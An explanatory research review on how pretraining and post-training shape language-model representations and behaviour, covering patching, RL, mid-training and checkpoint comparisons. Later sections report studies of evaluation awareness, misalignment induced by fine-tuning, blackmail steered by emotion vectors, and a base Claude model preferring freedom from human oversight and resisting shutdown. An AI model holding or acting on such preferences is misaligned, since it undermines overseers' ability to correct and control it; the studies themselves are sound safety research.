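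This is compatible with a change in the early weights, because the early layers process the question as well as the text, and changing them can alter what information the question's tokens receive from the text. It's also less surprising than it sounds, because by layer 16 the later tokens have already received information from the text, and replacing the text's activations is too late to change it. Laubrock therefore repeated the patching at 12 depths. In OLMo 2, patching the text's activations didn't transfer the difference at any depth. In Apertus, copying them from the SFT model into the base model transferred roughly a quarter to a half of the difference in the lower layers. From layer 14 onwards, the difference was at the positions after the text in both models.

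Stitching and patching aren't independent evidence, because stitching at a given layer is the same as patching every token there. The evidence for where authorship is localised also comes from only these two models.

### Negation, where post-training repaired the answers

Laubrock ran the same analyses on public data about geography. The models had to classify statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training, but some base models answered badly. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models had d′ scores of 0.80 and −0.88, where the highest possible score was 4.54. After SFT they scored 3.36 and 4.54.

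The base models may have judged statements by whether the city and country belong together, ignoring the word "not". A probe trained on the affirmative statements ranked the negated ones in the wrong order in both base models and in the right order after SFT. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly, and Laubrock suspects their pretraining data contained material resembling instructions. Post-training left Qwen3's answers unchanged and made OLMo 3's slightly worse.

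In OLMo 2, copying the SFT model's activations at the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already use the new activations correctly. Most of this effect remained when the statement came before the question, so the SFT model was encoding the negated statement differently before the task appeared in the prompt. In Apertus, the statement's activations transferred at most 23%, while activations at the tokens after it transferred 96% by layer 10. Laubrock compared Gemma 3 12B and 4B with their final versions, and the statement's activations transferred at most 45% and 19%, respectively.

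SFT repaired the same fault in both models, mainly by changing the representation of the statement in OLMo 2 and mainly through changes at the positions after the statement in Apertus. Probing alone would not have revealed this difference, because the probes were already perfect in both base models.

### What 2,000 examples can do

Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether something is true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. Post-training may repair a judgement when the data contain correct examples of it, and may damage it otherwise. A correlation across two datasets can't establish this, so he ran an experiment.

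He fine-tuned five versions of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from its original mix. Four of them also trained on 1,994 judgements of German news articles. One learned correct authorship labels, one learned random labels, and one learned to call the more formal articles AI-written regardless of who wrote them. The fourth learned to judge the articles' topic instead, to check whether practice at any judgement would help. The table gives d′ for authorship, averaged over three training runs.

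| Added judgements | New articles like those in training | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formal articles labelled "AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic instead of authorship | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correctly labelled articles made the model much better at judging whether newspaper and textbook texts were written by AI, including some texts from AI models that had written none of the training articles. It also made the model's judgements of chats worse than chance, probably because the model learned cues that indicate AI authorship in news but human authorship in chats.

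Laubrock trained a probe on news in the unmodified base model and applied it to the chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the versions trained on correct labels, and of 0.04 with those of the versions trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or short strings of characters tracked the answers less closely, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. Fine-tuning seems to have made the answers follow features that the base model already had, even where those features were misleading.

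This is the study's best evidence that post-training data can set the direction of a readout, because the versions differed only in their added judgements. It doesn't explain why the official post-training made authorship judgements worse. The version without added judgements didn't reproduce that decline, and it used about 2% of the original conversations and a lighter form of fine-tuning.

Outsiders can rerun the negation analyses, which use public data, but they can't rerun the authorship tests on the same material, because the chats and newspaper texts are private and the human textbook summaries are under copyright. The paper is a preprint with a single author, Laubrock. AI agents helped to write and run the analyses, and Claude helped to draft the manuscript and reviewed successive versions as a referee. Laubrock discloses all of this and reports many results that weaken his case, but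 independent replication would be more useful than further AI review.

### Behaviour stored in the prompt

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, also found large effects at particular positions in the prompt. When a model processes a token, it stores vectors called keys and values in the KV cache, and its attention layers use them when it processes later tokens. Loos and Eberle swapped this cache between a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, for 12 trained behaviours in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

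Habits such as always replying in German usually carried over when the original model was given the fine-tuned model's cache. Harmful tendencies largely carried over too. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did on its own, but its rate rose to 4.8% with the fine-tuned model's cache. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly didn't carry over, because they depended on the fine-tuned weights while the model was answering.

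Much of the shift came from a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation. These tokens were identical in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stores a behaviour at positions that are consistent across examples. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder supports this, since many of its chat-only latents are active mainly on such markers. Laubrock's prompts had no chat template, so the positions that matter may be wherever the task is stated in the prompt.

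The "base" model in these experiments had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiments show how a further narrow fine-tune works, not how a pretrained model becomes an assistant. The effect also depends on the training method. The fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache when they were trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

The cache experiment shows that whether post-training "changed the representation" depends on which tokens and which layer one has in mind. Laubrock counts a change at the question's tokens as a change in readout, because the model is already turning the text into an answer there. Loos and Eberle's unmodified model receives changed activations at similar positions and produces the new behaviour with its old weights, which looks like a new representation and an unchanged readout. Both descriptions are reasonable, so people who don't specify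 the tokens and layer can disagree even if they accept all the same measurements.

### Do changes in late layers need changes in early ones?

For evidence that late changes can depend on early ones, Laubrock cites Yifan Zhou (not one of the authors of *LIMA*), but his reference list points to the wrong paper. The relevant test is by Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*. It resembles stitching but measures an interaction of the same form as the one between pretraining and post-training data. Let Y(U, L) be how strongly a hybrid prefers the post-trained model's next token over the base model's, where U supplies the lower layers and L the upper ones. With B for the base model and D for its post-trained descendant, the interaction is

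[Y(D, D) − Y(D, B)] − [Y(B, D) − Y(B, B)].

It is zero if the new upper layers have the same effect whichever lower layers feed them.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned upper layers raised the preference by 2.44 logits on top of their own lower layers, but by only 0.76 on top of the base model's. Less than a third of their effect therefore remained without the changes to the lower layers. By contrast, the upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics, had almost the same effect on mathematics prompts with either set of lower layers (3.28 logits with their own and 3.43 with the base model's).

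Released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical responses in formats such as JSON. One model in each pair received ordinary instructions, while the other had to learn invented codes such as "::DAX::". Using the codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, presumably because the lower layers had to learn what the codes meant. Two models that start from the same weights and learn the same responses can therefore use their layers differently, and their outputs wouldn't reveal the difference.

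*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), which Laubrock cites, measures how far the next-token prediction decoded from each layer is from the model's final prediction. In six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the instruction-tuned model settled on its prediction later. Swapping the late MLPs had the largest effect on this delay. This is compatible with Laubrock's finding about early layers, because late layers can control when a prediction settles while early layers affect which answer it favours.

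### A property followed through the stages of training

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether models distinguish a test from ordinary use, which developers also track in closed models such as Claude. Part of their study follows this through the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and 32B. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator, then tested whether that direction could separate real user requests from questions in an honesty benchmark.

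The direction already worked to some extent in the base models and worked better after SFT. It hardly changed between SFT and the later stages, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but its similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. Here too, SFT seems to have reshaped something already present, which the later stages left mostly unchanged.

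A judge model found some sign of evaluation awareness in 0.5% of the 7B base model's responses and in 3.7% after SFT. In the 32B model, the share rose from 0.9% to 3.4% and eventually to 6.1%. But across all the models Heidari and colleagues tested, the strength of the direction on a prompt barely predicted whether the response would mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction predicted this just as well. Steering along the direction did make several models mention tests more often. Heidari and colleagues say in their abstract that this effect grows at every stage, but it does so only in the 7B model. In the 32B family, the base model responded most strongly to steering.

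The benchmark questions and user requests also differ in topic, style and length, which may explain part of the separation. The base model plausibly already represents evaluation, but this test can't rule out the simpler explanation that it is only picking up on those other differences.

### A preserved representation doesn't settle where a behaviour comes from

In Laubrock's training experiment, every version of OLMo 2 had the same pretraining. On the newspaper segments, probes at the last token scored between 2.93 and 3.14 in the four versions he probed, close to the base model's 3.14. The same versions' answers scored between −0.35 and 2.18, a range that their shared pretraining can't explain. Someone who looked only at the probes would find the representation intact and might attribute the model's answers to pretraining.

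Attributing the 2.18 entirely to post-training would be equally wrong. The judgements seem to rely on features that the base model already had, and 2,000 examples might have had much less effect on a model pretrained on different text. Laubrock's experiment can't test this because it used only one base model.

These results give mixed support to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Two thousand short judgements had a large effect, much as LIMA's 1,000 examples did, and the features they relied on appear to have been in the model already. But the judgements affected whether the answers were right, not just their format. In the negation test, SFT also changed how OLMo 2 encoded the statements themselves.

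A bad readout can also start in pretraining. The base model of Qwen3 8B already ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a d′ of −0.68, and the post-trained model scored −0.80. Someone who saw only the post-trained score might blame post-training.

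## Do mid-training and heavy reinforcement learning change the comparison?

Laubrock found that the base version of OLMo 3 already judged negated statements perfectly, and he suspected that its pretraining data contained something like instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025) confirms that the base model was trained on instruction data, during a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens. Flan made up 5% of those tokens, and the fine-tuning set for Tulu 3, an earlier assistant, made up 1.1%. At least another 7.8% was worked reasoning, including traces written by Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron models.

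Comparing this base model with its assistant shows what post-training added to a model already trained on the output of several assistants. Heidari and colleagues, for example, found a weak evaluation-awareness direction in the OLMo 3 base models. That direction may come from human writing about tests or from the reasoning of post-trained models.

OLMo 2 has the same problem. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the model's mid-training pool includes 17 billion tokens of Flan as well as synthetic mathematics. Flan was one of the two post-training datasets that Itzhak and colleagues swapped, so repeating their experiment on OLMo 2 would mean tuning the model on data it had probably already been trained on. Mid-training on instructions doesn't make a base model an assistant, though. The OLMo 2 base model that Laubrock tested still did badly on negation, and supervised fine-tuning fixed this.

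A checkpoint labelled "base" may already have been trained on instruction data. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes three versions of a 400-billion-parameter model, which are a base model trained on 17 trillion tokens, a lightly post-trained chat model, and "TrueBase", a checkpoint from the same run at 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data. This suggests that the 17-trillion-token model saw instruction data, but its model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, describes it as "prior to any instruction tuning". The two descriptions can both be accurate if the model learned to predict the instruction data as ordinary text, without a separate fine-tuning stage. VentureBeat reports that developers typically introduce such data in the later phases of pretraining.

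TrueBase is a better baseline than most, but comparing it with the full base won't isolate the effect of the instruction data. The full base also saw 7 trillion more tokens and went through annealing, in which the developer lowers the learning rate towards the end of training. Arcee lowered it from 0.0008 to 0.00008 for most of the model's weights, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). To isolate the effect of the instruction data, Arcee would have to repeat the last 7 trillion tokens of training without that data.

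### How one model's post-training enters another's pretraining

QwQ learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (RL). Its reasoning traces contain whatever habits that training rewarded, such as checking an intermediate result or starting again after an error. When OLMo 3's developers included 1.87 billion tokens of these traces in mid-training, the new base model learned to predict the habits before its own post-training. Someone comparing its checkpoints would attribute these habits to pretraining, although they came from an earlier model's post-training, as OpenAI's goblins did.

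Text by and about assistants can also enter pretraining data without anyone planning it. Users post chats, publishers print machine-written articles, journalists describe how assistants behave, and the next crawl collects the pages. This plausibly explains why Dumas and colleagues' hybrid of the two Gemma models named ChatGPT when they asked who had trained it, since Google presumably didn't teach Gemma to say that. The talkie base model is a useful contrast because it was trained on English text from before 1931, which no assistant could have written or appeared in.

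In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this loop on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each model over five generations, using only text generated by the previous generation. A control model received the same amount of training on fresh real text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

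An SAE from the original Pythia fitted each synthetic generation worse, relative to the control. Training the SAE further mostly restored its reconstructions, but its individual latents remained less useful for detecting concepts, even though the full set still contained the information. In Gemma, the effects varied by layer. Gupte and colleagues show that machine-written text alone can change a model's representations. But real corpora mix it with human text, and none of these models had been trained as an assistant, so the experiment can't show how far a trained habit would spread.

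### The same finished model against two baselines

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurements of how much the choice of baseline matters. They mid-trained open base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, science and chats, then applied RL. Some of the mid-training data would count as post-training data elsewhere. One source is called "Nemotron Post-Training", and another is a set of users' conversations with GPT-4 in which the speakers are marked "User:" and "Assistant:".

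They compared the checkpoints of three 8-billion-parameter models using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The table shows the lowest CKA values they report across layers and kinds of text, and the share of correct attempts at 200 held-out mathematics problems.

| Model | CKA, base and mid-trained | CKA, mid-trained and after RL | Correct answers: base → mid-trained → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.63 (last layer, mathematics) | 0.9997 | 16.9% → 75.5% → 79.5% |
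| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.71 (layer 29, web text) | 0.9996 | 2.6% → 43.1% → 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.41 (layer 48, mathematics) | 0.9993 | 66.6% → 61.6% → 83.0% |

IBM's finished Granite model, trained with RL, has a similarity above 0.999 to the mid-trained version at every layer, but as low as 0.63 to the original base. If IBM had released only the mid-trained version and called it the base model, an outsider comparing the two releases would have concluded that almost everything in the finished model was there from pretraining.

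The change from the base model to the mid-trained model also follows no common pattern. In Granite it is greatest in the last layer. In Nemotron-H, which combines attention layers with Mamba layers, similarity on mathematics falls to 0.41 at layer 48 and recovers to about 0.75 at the end. Some of the change may have little to do with reasoning or chats, because even brief further training on ordinary text lowered the CKA of Iyer and Shani's Llama controls.

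### What a similarity of 0.999 can hide

Before computing CKA, Runwal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens in a text. If RL replaced the activation at one token of a 200-token prompt with an unrelated vector of equal length, the average would move by less than 1% of that length. Averaging could therefore hide the kind of effects reported by Laubrock and by Loos and Eberle, which were large at just a few positions, such as the question or the markers between turns.

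The comparison also used the same Wikipedia articles, web pages and mathematics questions for every checkpoint. RL trains a model on its own attempts, so any new representations might appear only once the model is several hundred tokens into a solution, in which case the comparison would miss them.

The small sample is another reason for caution, because it biases CKA upward. Each comparison used 200 texts, and LLaMA's activations have 4,096 dimensions. With n texts and d dimensions, this version of CKA has an expected value of about d/(n + d) even for two sets of unrelated random numbers, or 0.95 here. The bias should be much smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions, and CKA did fall to 0.41 in at least one comparison. The researchers resampled the texts to check stability, but resampling can't remove a bias that affects every sample.

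Even without these problems, a tiny internal change could explain LLaMA's gain of 21.5 percentage points, because small effects compound over a long solution. If a model avoids a fatal mistake at each token with probability 0.9992, it gets through a 1,000-token solution 45% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.9996 lifts this to 67%, although the two models would behave almost identically at any given token. (These numbers are invented, and real mistakes aren't independent.) High similarity is therefore weak evidence about how much RL changed what the model can do.

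### Mid-training data matter more after reinforcement learning

Runwal and colleagues also varied the data at both stages, producing a small version of the two-by-two grid. At each stage, one dataset covered mathematics and code, and the other added science. The table gives scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and mid-training mix | Before RL | After RL without science | After RL with science |
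|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B, without science | 19.02 | 35.52 | 35.69 |
| Granite-3.3 8B, with science | 29.12 | 52.86 | 51.52 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, without science | 19.53 | 23.06 | 24.75 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, with science | 21.04 | 34.01 | 36.03 |
| Mistral-7B, without science | 15.99 | 29.12 | 28.28 |
| Mistral-7B, with science | 24.07 | 40.91 | 41.75 |

For Granite, adding science data to mid-training has a main effect of 16.6 points, adding it to RL has a main effect of −0.6, and the interaction is only 1.5, so the mid-training data matters far more here. In LLaMA, adding science data to mid-training raised the score by 1.5 points before RL and by 11 points after both versions had been through the same RL, so comparing the models before RL would have seriously understated its effect.

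Answer format may explain part of this. Before RL, LLaMA with either mix scored below the 25 expected from random guessing among four options. Mid-training may have taught the model more than it could express in a gradable answer, in which case RL fixed how it answered and made that learning show up in the score. Each score also comes from the best checkpoint in its run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

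RL on its own did much less, and its effect depended on the model it started from. Scores on a hard mathematics competition stayed near zero when RL was applied directly to the Granite base, although it changed the weights by about as much as it did after mid-training.

### Small changes to the weights

Relative to their size, Granite's weights changed about 580 times as much in mid-training as in RL. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, had already found a similar contrast by comparing public checkpoints of models ranging from 7 billion parameters to the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After RL, in which they include preference optimisation, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

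They then retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The results matched or beat full training on every test. In the two models, 94.0% and 90.5% of the weights ended up the same as in the fully trained versions, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. The other weights apparently contributed little to training.

The term "small subnetwork" can be misleading, however. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so the 14% that changed amount to about 94 billion. The changes also appear in nearly every matrix and have almost full rank (99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum in four models), so they aren't confined to a few directions in activation space and can alter every activation despite being sparse.

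The number format explains at least part of the sparsity. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, so a step of 0.000001 doesn't change the bfloat16 weight until dozens of similar steps have accumulated in a more precise copy. The paper cites Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

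*The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that RL changes the weights that matter most to a matrix's main directions less often than chance would predict, and argues that rounding amplifies this tendency rather than creating it. Both accounts could be true, but neither justifies treating the share of changed weights as the share of behaviour due to post-training.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or select them?

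Most of this argument concerns RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model's answer is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

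pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

The results below come from Qwen2.5-7B as the researchers trained it on 2,000 mathematics problems.

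| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts. A version trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution had a valid chain of reasoning.

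They conclude that the base model bounds what this kind of RL can achieve. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve. Their coding experiment started from an instruction-tuned model, and the RL version solved one problem that the starting model hadn't.

Overall pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve particular new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looks for such gains by tracking the problems that the base model failed on all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, while other problems that had been solvable no longer were. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

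This weakens Yue and colleagues' conclusion, but 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Sampling the base model again would therefore solve some of the problems counted as unsolved. Runwal and colleagues' evidence is weaker still on this point, since they counted coding problems as "unsolved" after the mid-trained model had failed them only 16 times.

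*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that RL improves steps a model can already do, and so lets it build solutions that it couldn't produce before. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30% of the time, it completes all ten about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises each step to 80%, the model succeeds 11% of the time. Much of the dispute over whether this is a new ability is about whether to count the individual steps, which the base model could already do some of the time, or the whole solution, which it almost never produced.

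The answer also seems to depend on the task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that RL sharpens what the base model already does well but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already fits the task. Mid-training complicates the comparison because it moves the edge of the base model's competence. If a base model was trained on millions of solutions by reasoning models, RL may appear only to select behaviours that the model had already learned through distillation.

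### Steering a base model to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues test the selection account by steering a base model's activations. They sort the sentences of a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result, and train a steering vector for each kind in the base model. The base model then writes a solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two models would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add.

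If the base model has the reasoning skills and lacks only a sense of when to use them, this hybrid should perform nearly as well as the reasoning model. For four Qwen2.5 models trained only with RL, the hybrid closed an average of 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models, with 5% to 12% of tokens steered. For four distilled models, it closed 11%. When random directions replaced the learned vectors, the two models tested performed worse than their base models. When the kind of step was chosen at random, the hybrid closed only 20% to 28% of the gap.

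Small and large models differ in a way the 76% average doesn't show, and the difference matters for conclusions about frontier models. These figures are for the models trained only with RL.

| Base model | Gap closed, school mathematics | Gap closed, MATH500 | Gap closed, other competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
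| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |

On the harder tests, the hybrid closed only about half of the gap in the two larger models. The rest could be due to new skills, or to timing that a few vectors can't capture. The hybrid also relies heavily on the reasoning model, which determines where to intervene, how strongly and with which vectors. Its success therefore shows that the base model can carry out the steps with this guidance, which is a weaker result than solving the problem unaided.

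The contrast with distillation agrees with Yue and colleagues' results, although Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may capture the changes from distillation less well. In QwQ, which had both kinds of training, the vectors closed about 20% of the gap, similar to the result for the distilled models. "RL only selects" therefore poorly describes a finished model's post-training whenever supervised examples of reasoning came before RL.

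### How much post-training is there?

Researchers can at least count the training data of open models. *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, 34 billion for mid-training and 1.6 billion for post-training. Post-training data are 0.03% of the total.

That figure leaves out the text generated during RL, so it doesn't measure the share of computing power. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps with 1,024 attempts each, so 2,000 problems led to about 460,000 attempted solutions. At the maximum length, these would contain 3.8 billion tokens, which is still less than 0.1% of the number in OLMo's pretraining data. If every post-training token for OLMo had required 100 times as much computation as a pretraining token, post-training would still have used only about 3% of the total computation.

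OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the amounts for each training stage of their recent frontier models, so even this rough calculation is impossible for those models. The experiments above mostly use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and RL on single questions in mathematics, code or science. Frontier agents also have to use software tools over many steps, and Yue and colleagues suggest that training on such tasks could overcome the limits they found.

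Some effects grow as RL continues. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 kept falling. Runwal and colleagues found that the share of weights changed by more than 1% rose from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% at step 960, though most of the total movement came in the first 200 to 400 steps. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that updates spread to more weights as training proceeds.

These are measurements of answers and weights. Runwal and colleagues compared representations only between finished stages, so their CKA of 0.999 can't show what happens as RL takes up a larger share of training. Finding out would require comparing checkpoints from a much longer run, token by token, on the models' own solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero allows a partial test because it went through more than 8,000 steps of RL directly from a base model, and both sets of weights are public. Mukherjee and colleagues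 compared the two models' weights, and the activations could also be compared.

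## What have developers found by comparing checkpoints of their own frontier models?

Anthropic ran the same inputs through the base and finished versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared the activations, publishing results in April and July 2026. By the model's release in September 2025, it had also compared two snapshots from within post-training. OpenAI made a similar comparison with GPT-4o and found that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened a latent for a misaligned persona, but the model was already an assistant before that fine-tuning. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from one model, Sonnet 4.5, whose size Anthropic doesn't disclose and which newer Sonnets have replaced.

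### The same emotion probes on two checkpoints

For the April comparison, Anthropic tested both checkpoints with the same 171 emotion vectors, which it had built from the finished model's activations on short stories. The researchers wrote neutral questions and emotionally difficult prompts, such as one from a user who has stopped seeing friends because only the AI understands them. They took the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and measured its cosine similarity with each vector.

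The two checkpoints' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. Squaring these correlations shows that the base model's readings account for about 69% of the variation in the finished model's readings on neutral prompts, but only 45% on difficult ones. Anthropic says post-training "largely preserves" the base model's pattern, which somewhat overstates the similarity on difficult prompts.

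| Emotion vector | Base | Finished model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Thankful | 0.020 | 0.039 | +0.019 |
| Calm | 0.007 | 0.011 | +0.004 |
| Desperate | −0.007 | −0.013 | −0.006 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

Anthropic describes this as a move towards gloomy, low-arousal states. The shift towards low arousal is clear, but "serene", "peaceful" and "thankful" also rose, and "serene" ended up higher than "gloomy". "Desperate" and "calm", the two vectors that strongly affected blackmail when the researchers steered with them, hardly changed. These averages don't come from the blackmail scenario, though, so they can't show what post-training did there.

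The changes were nearly the same for both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. If post-training added the same vector s to the activation at the colon for every prompt, the reading on each emotion vector v would change by roughly v · s, and the two sets of changes would correlate perfectly. So post-training mainly shifted the model's activations in a similar way at the start of every reply, rather than making it react more gloomily to sad messages.

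That might reflect a more sober character. Anthropic's sample replies suggest this, since the finished model's are blunter about flattery and more uneasy about being retired. The differences also grow in later layers, where the model may be setting the tone of its reply. But the colon may also have a different role after post-training. In a base model, it introduces one speaker's lines in a transcript, while in the finished model it always marks the start of the model's own turn. Subtracting s from the finished model and checking whether its replies became more cheerful would help separate these explanations.

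### What the base model prefers

Anthropic also asked both checkpoints to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and turned the choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. The rankings were similar, except that the finished model ranked misaligned and unsafe activities much lower. The table shows a few of the activities and how active the "hostile" vector was as the model processed each one.

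| Activity | Elo, base | Elo, finished | "Hostile", base | "Hostile", finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be free from human oversight and monitoring | 1619 | 620 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Resist being shut down or modified | 1599 | 1008 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Proofread text | 1574 | 1679 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Write and debug Python all day | 1429 | 1589 | −0.013 | −0.014 |
| Help a fugitive evade the police | 1405 | 740 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

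The base model's preferences were weak, so the researchers counted each of its choices as a simple win or loss. This puts the two Elo columns on different scales, but the order within each column is still informative. The base model ranked freedom from oversight above proofreading and programming, while the finished model ranked it far below both.

The "hostile" readings barely changed, and the "blissful" readings fell by at most 0.007 on all five activities, including the harmless ones, so these two readings can't explain why freedom from oversight fell so far. Anthropic concludes that pretraining largely established the link between emotion vectors and preferences, and that the finished model uses it. This seems right for ordinary tasks, but for the activities that matter most for safety, post-training apparently changed something these two vectors don't measure.

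As with the blackmail, the comparison can't show whether the base model's ranking comes from stories about rebellious AIs or from more ordinary text, such as people's complaints about being watched at work.

### A base model that already sounds like an assistant

When asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the base model described itself as an AI assistant that Anthropic had created "to be helpful, harmless, and honest". The question mentioned Anthropic, so the model's use of the name proves little. However, the question didn't contain the company's old slogan for its assistants, which the model produced before any post-training. The model also wrote that it would accept being retired, but in the forced choices it chose resisting shutdown over proofreading, so neither test alone is a good guide to its attitude.

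The model could have learned this in more than one way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 lists the training data as public web text up to July 2025, data from third parties and contractors, conversations from Claude users who had opted in, and data generated inside the company. It calls all of this "the above pretraining process". By July 2025, the web also contained many articles about Claude and examples of its replies.

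Like OLMo 3's base model, this one was therefore very probably trained on AI-written text as well as human text. Its general representation of sadness may well come mostly from human stories, but its representation of how an assistant feels just before replying is more likely to come partly from earlier Claude models. So the shift towards brooding is partly a difference between the new Claude and the base model's imitation of older assistants.

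This weakens one step in Anthropic's argument. The researchers find that the emotion vectors also apply to users and fictional characters, and infer that the model largely inherited them from pretraining. That inference is reasonable, and the comparison of checkpoints supports it, but the comparison doesn't support the separate claim that the model learned the vectors from human-authored text.

### Do the vectors mean the same thing in both models?

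The emotion comparison assumes that a vector built from the finished model has the same meaning in the base model. Anthropic states this assumption but doesn't measure how far the directions moved between the two models. If post-training had rotated the "brooding" direction, the base model would score low on the new direction even if it represented brooding just as strongly along the old one.

The best evidence for the assumption is that the vectors also steer the base model. Adding the "blissful" vector while the base model read an activity increased its preference for that activity, and adding "hostile" decreased it. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering the finished model had a correlation of 0.85 with how closely each vector's activation tracked the model's preferences. The same correlation in the base model was 0.87, so the vectors have a meaningful effect there too.

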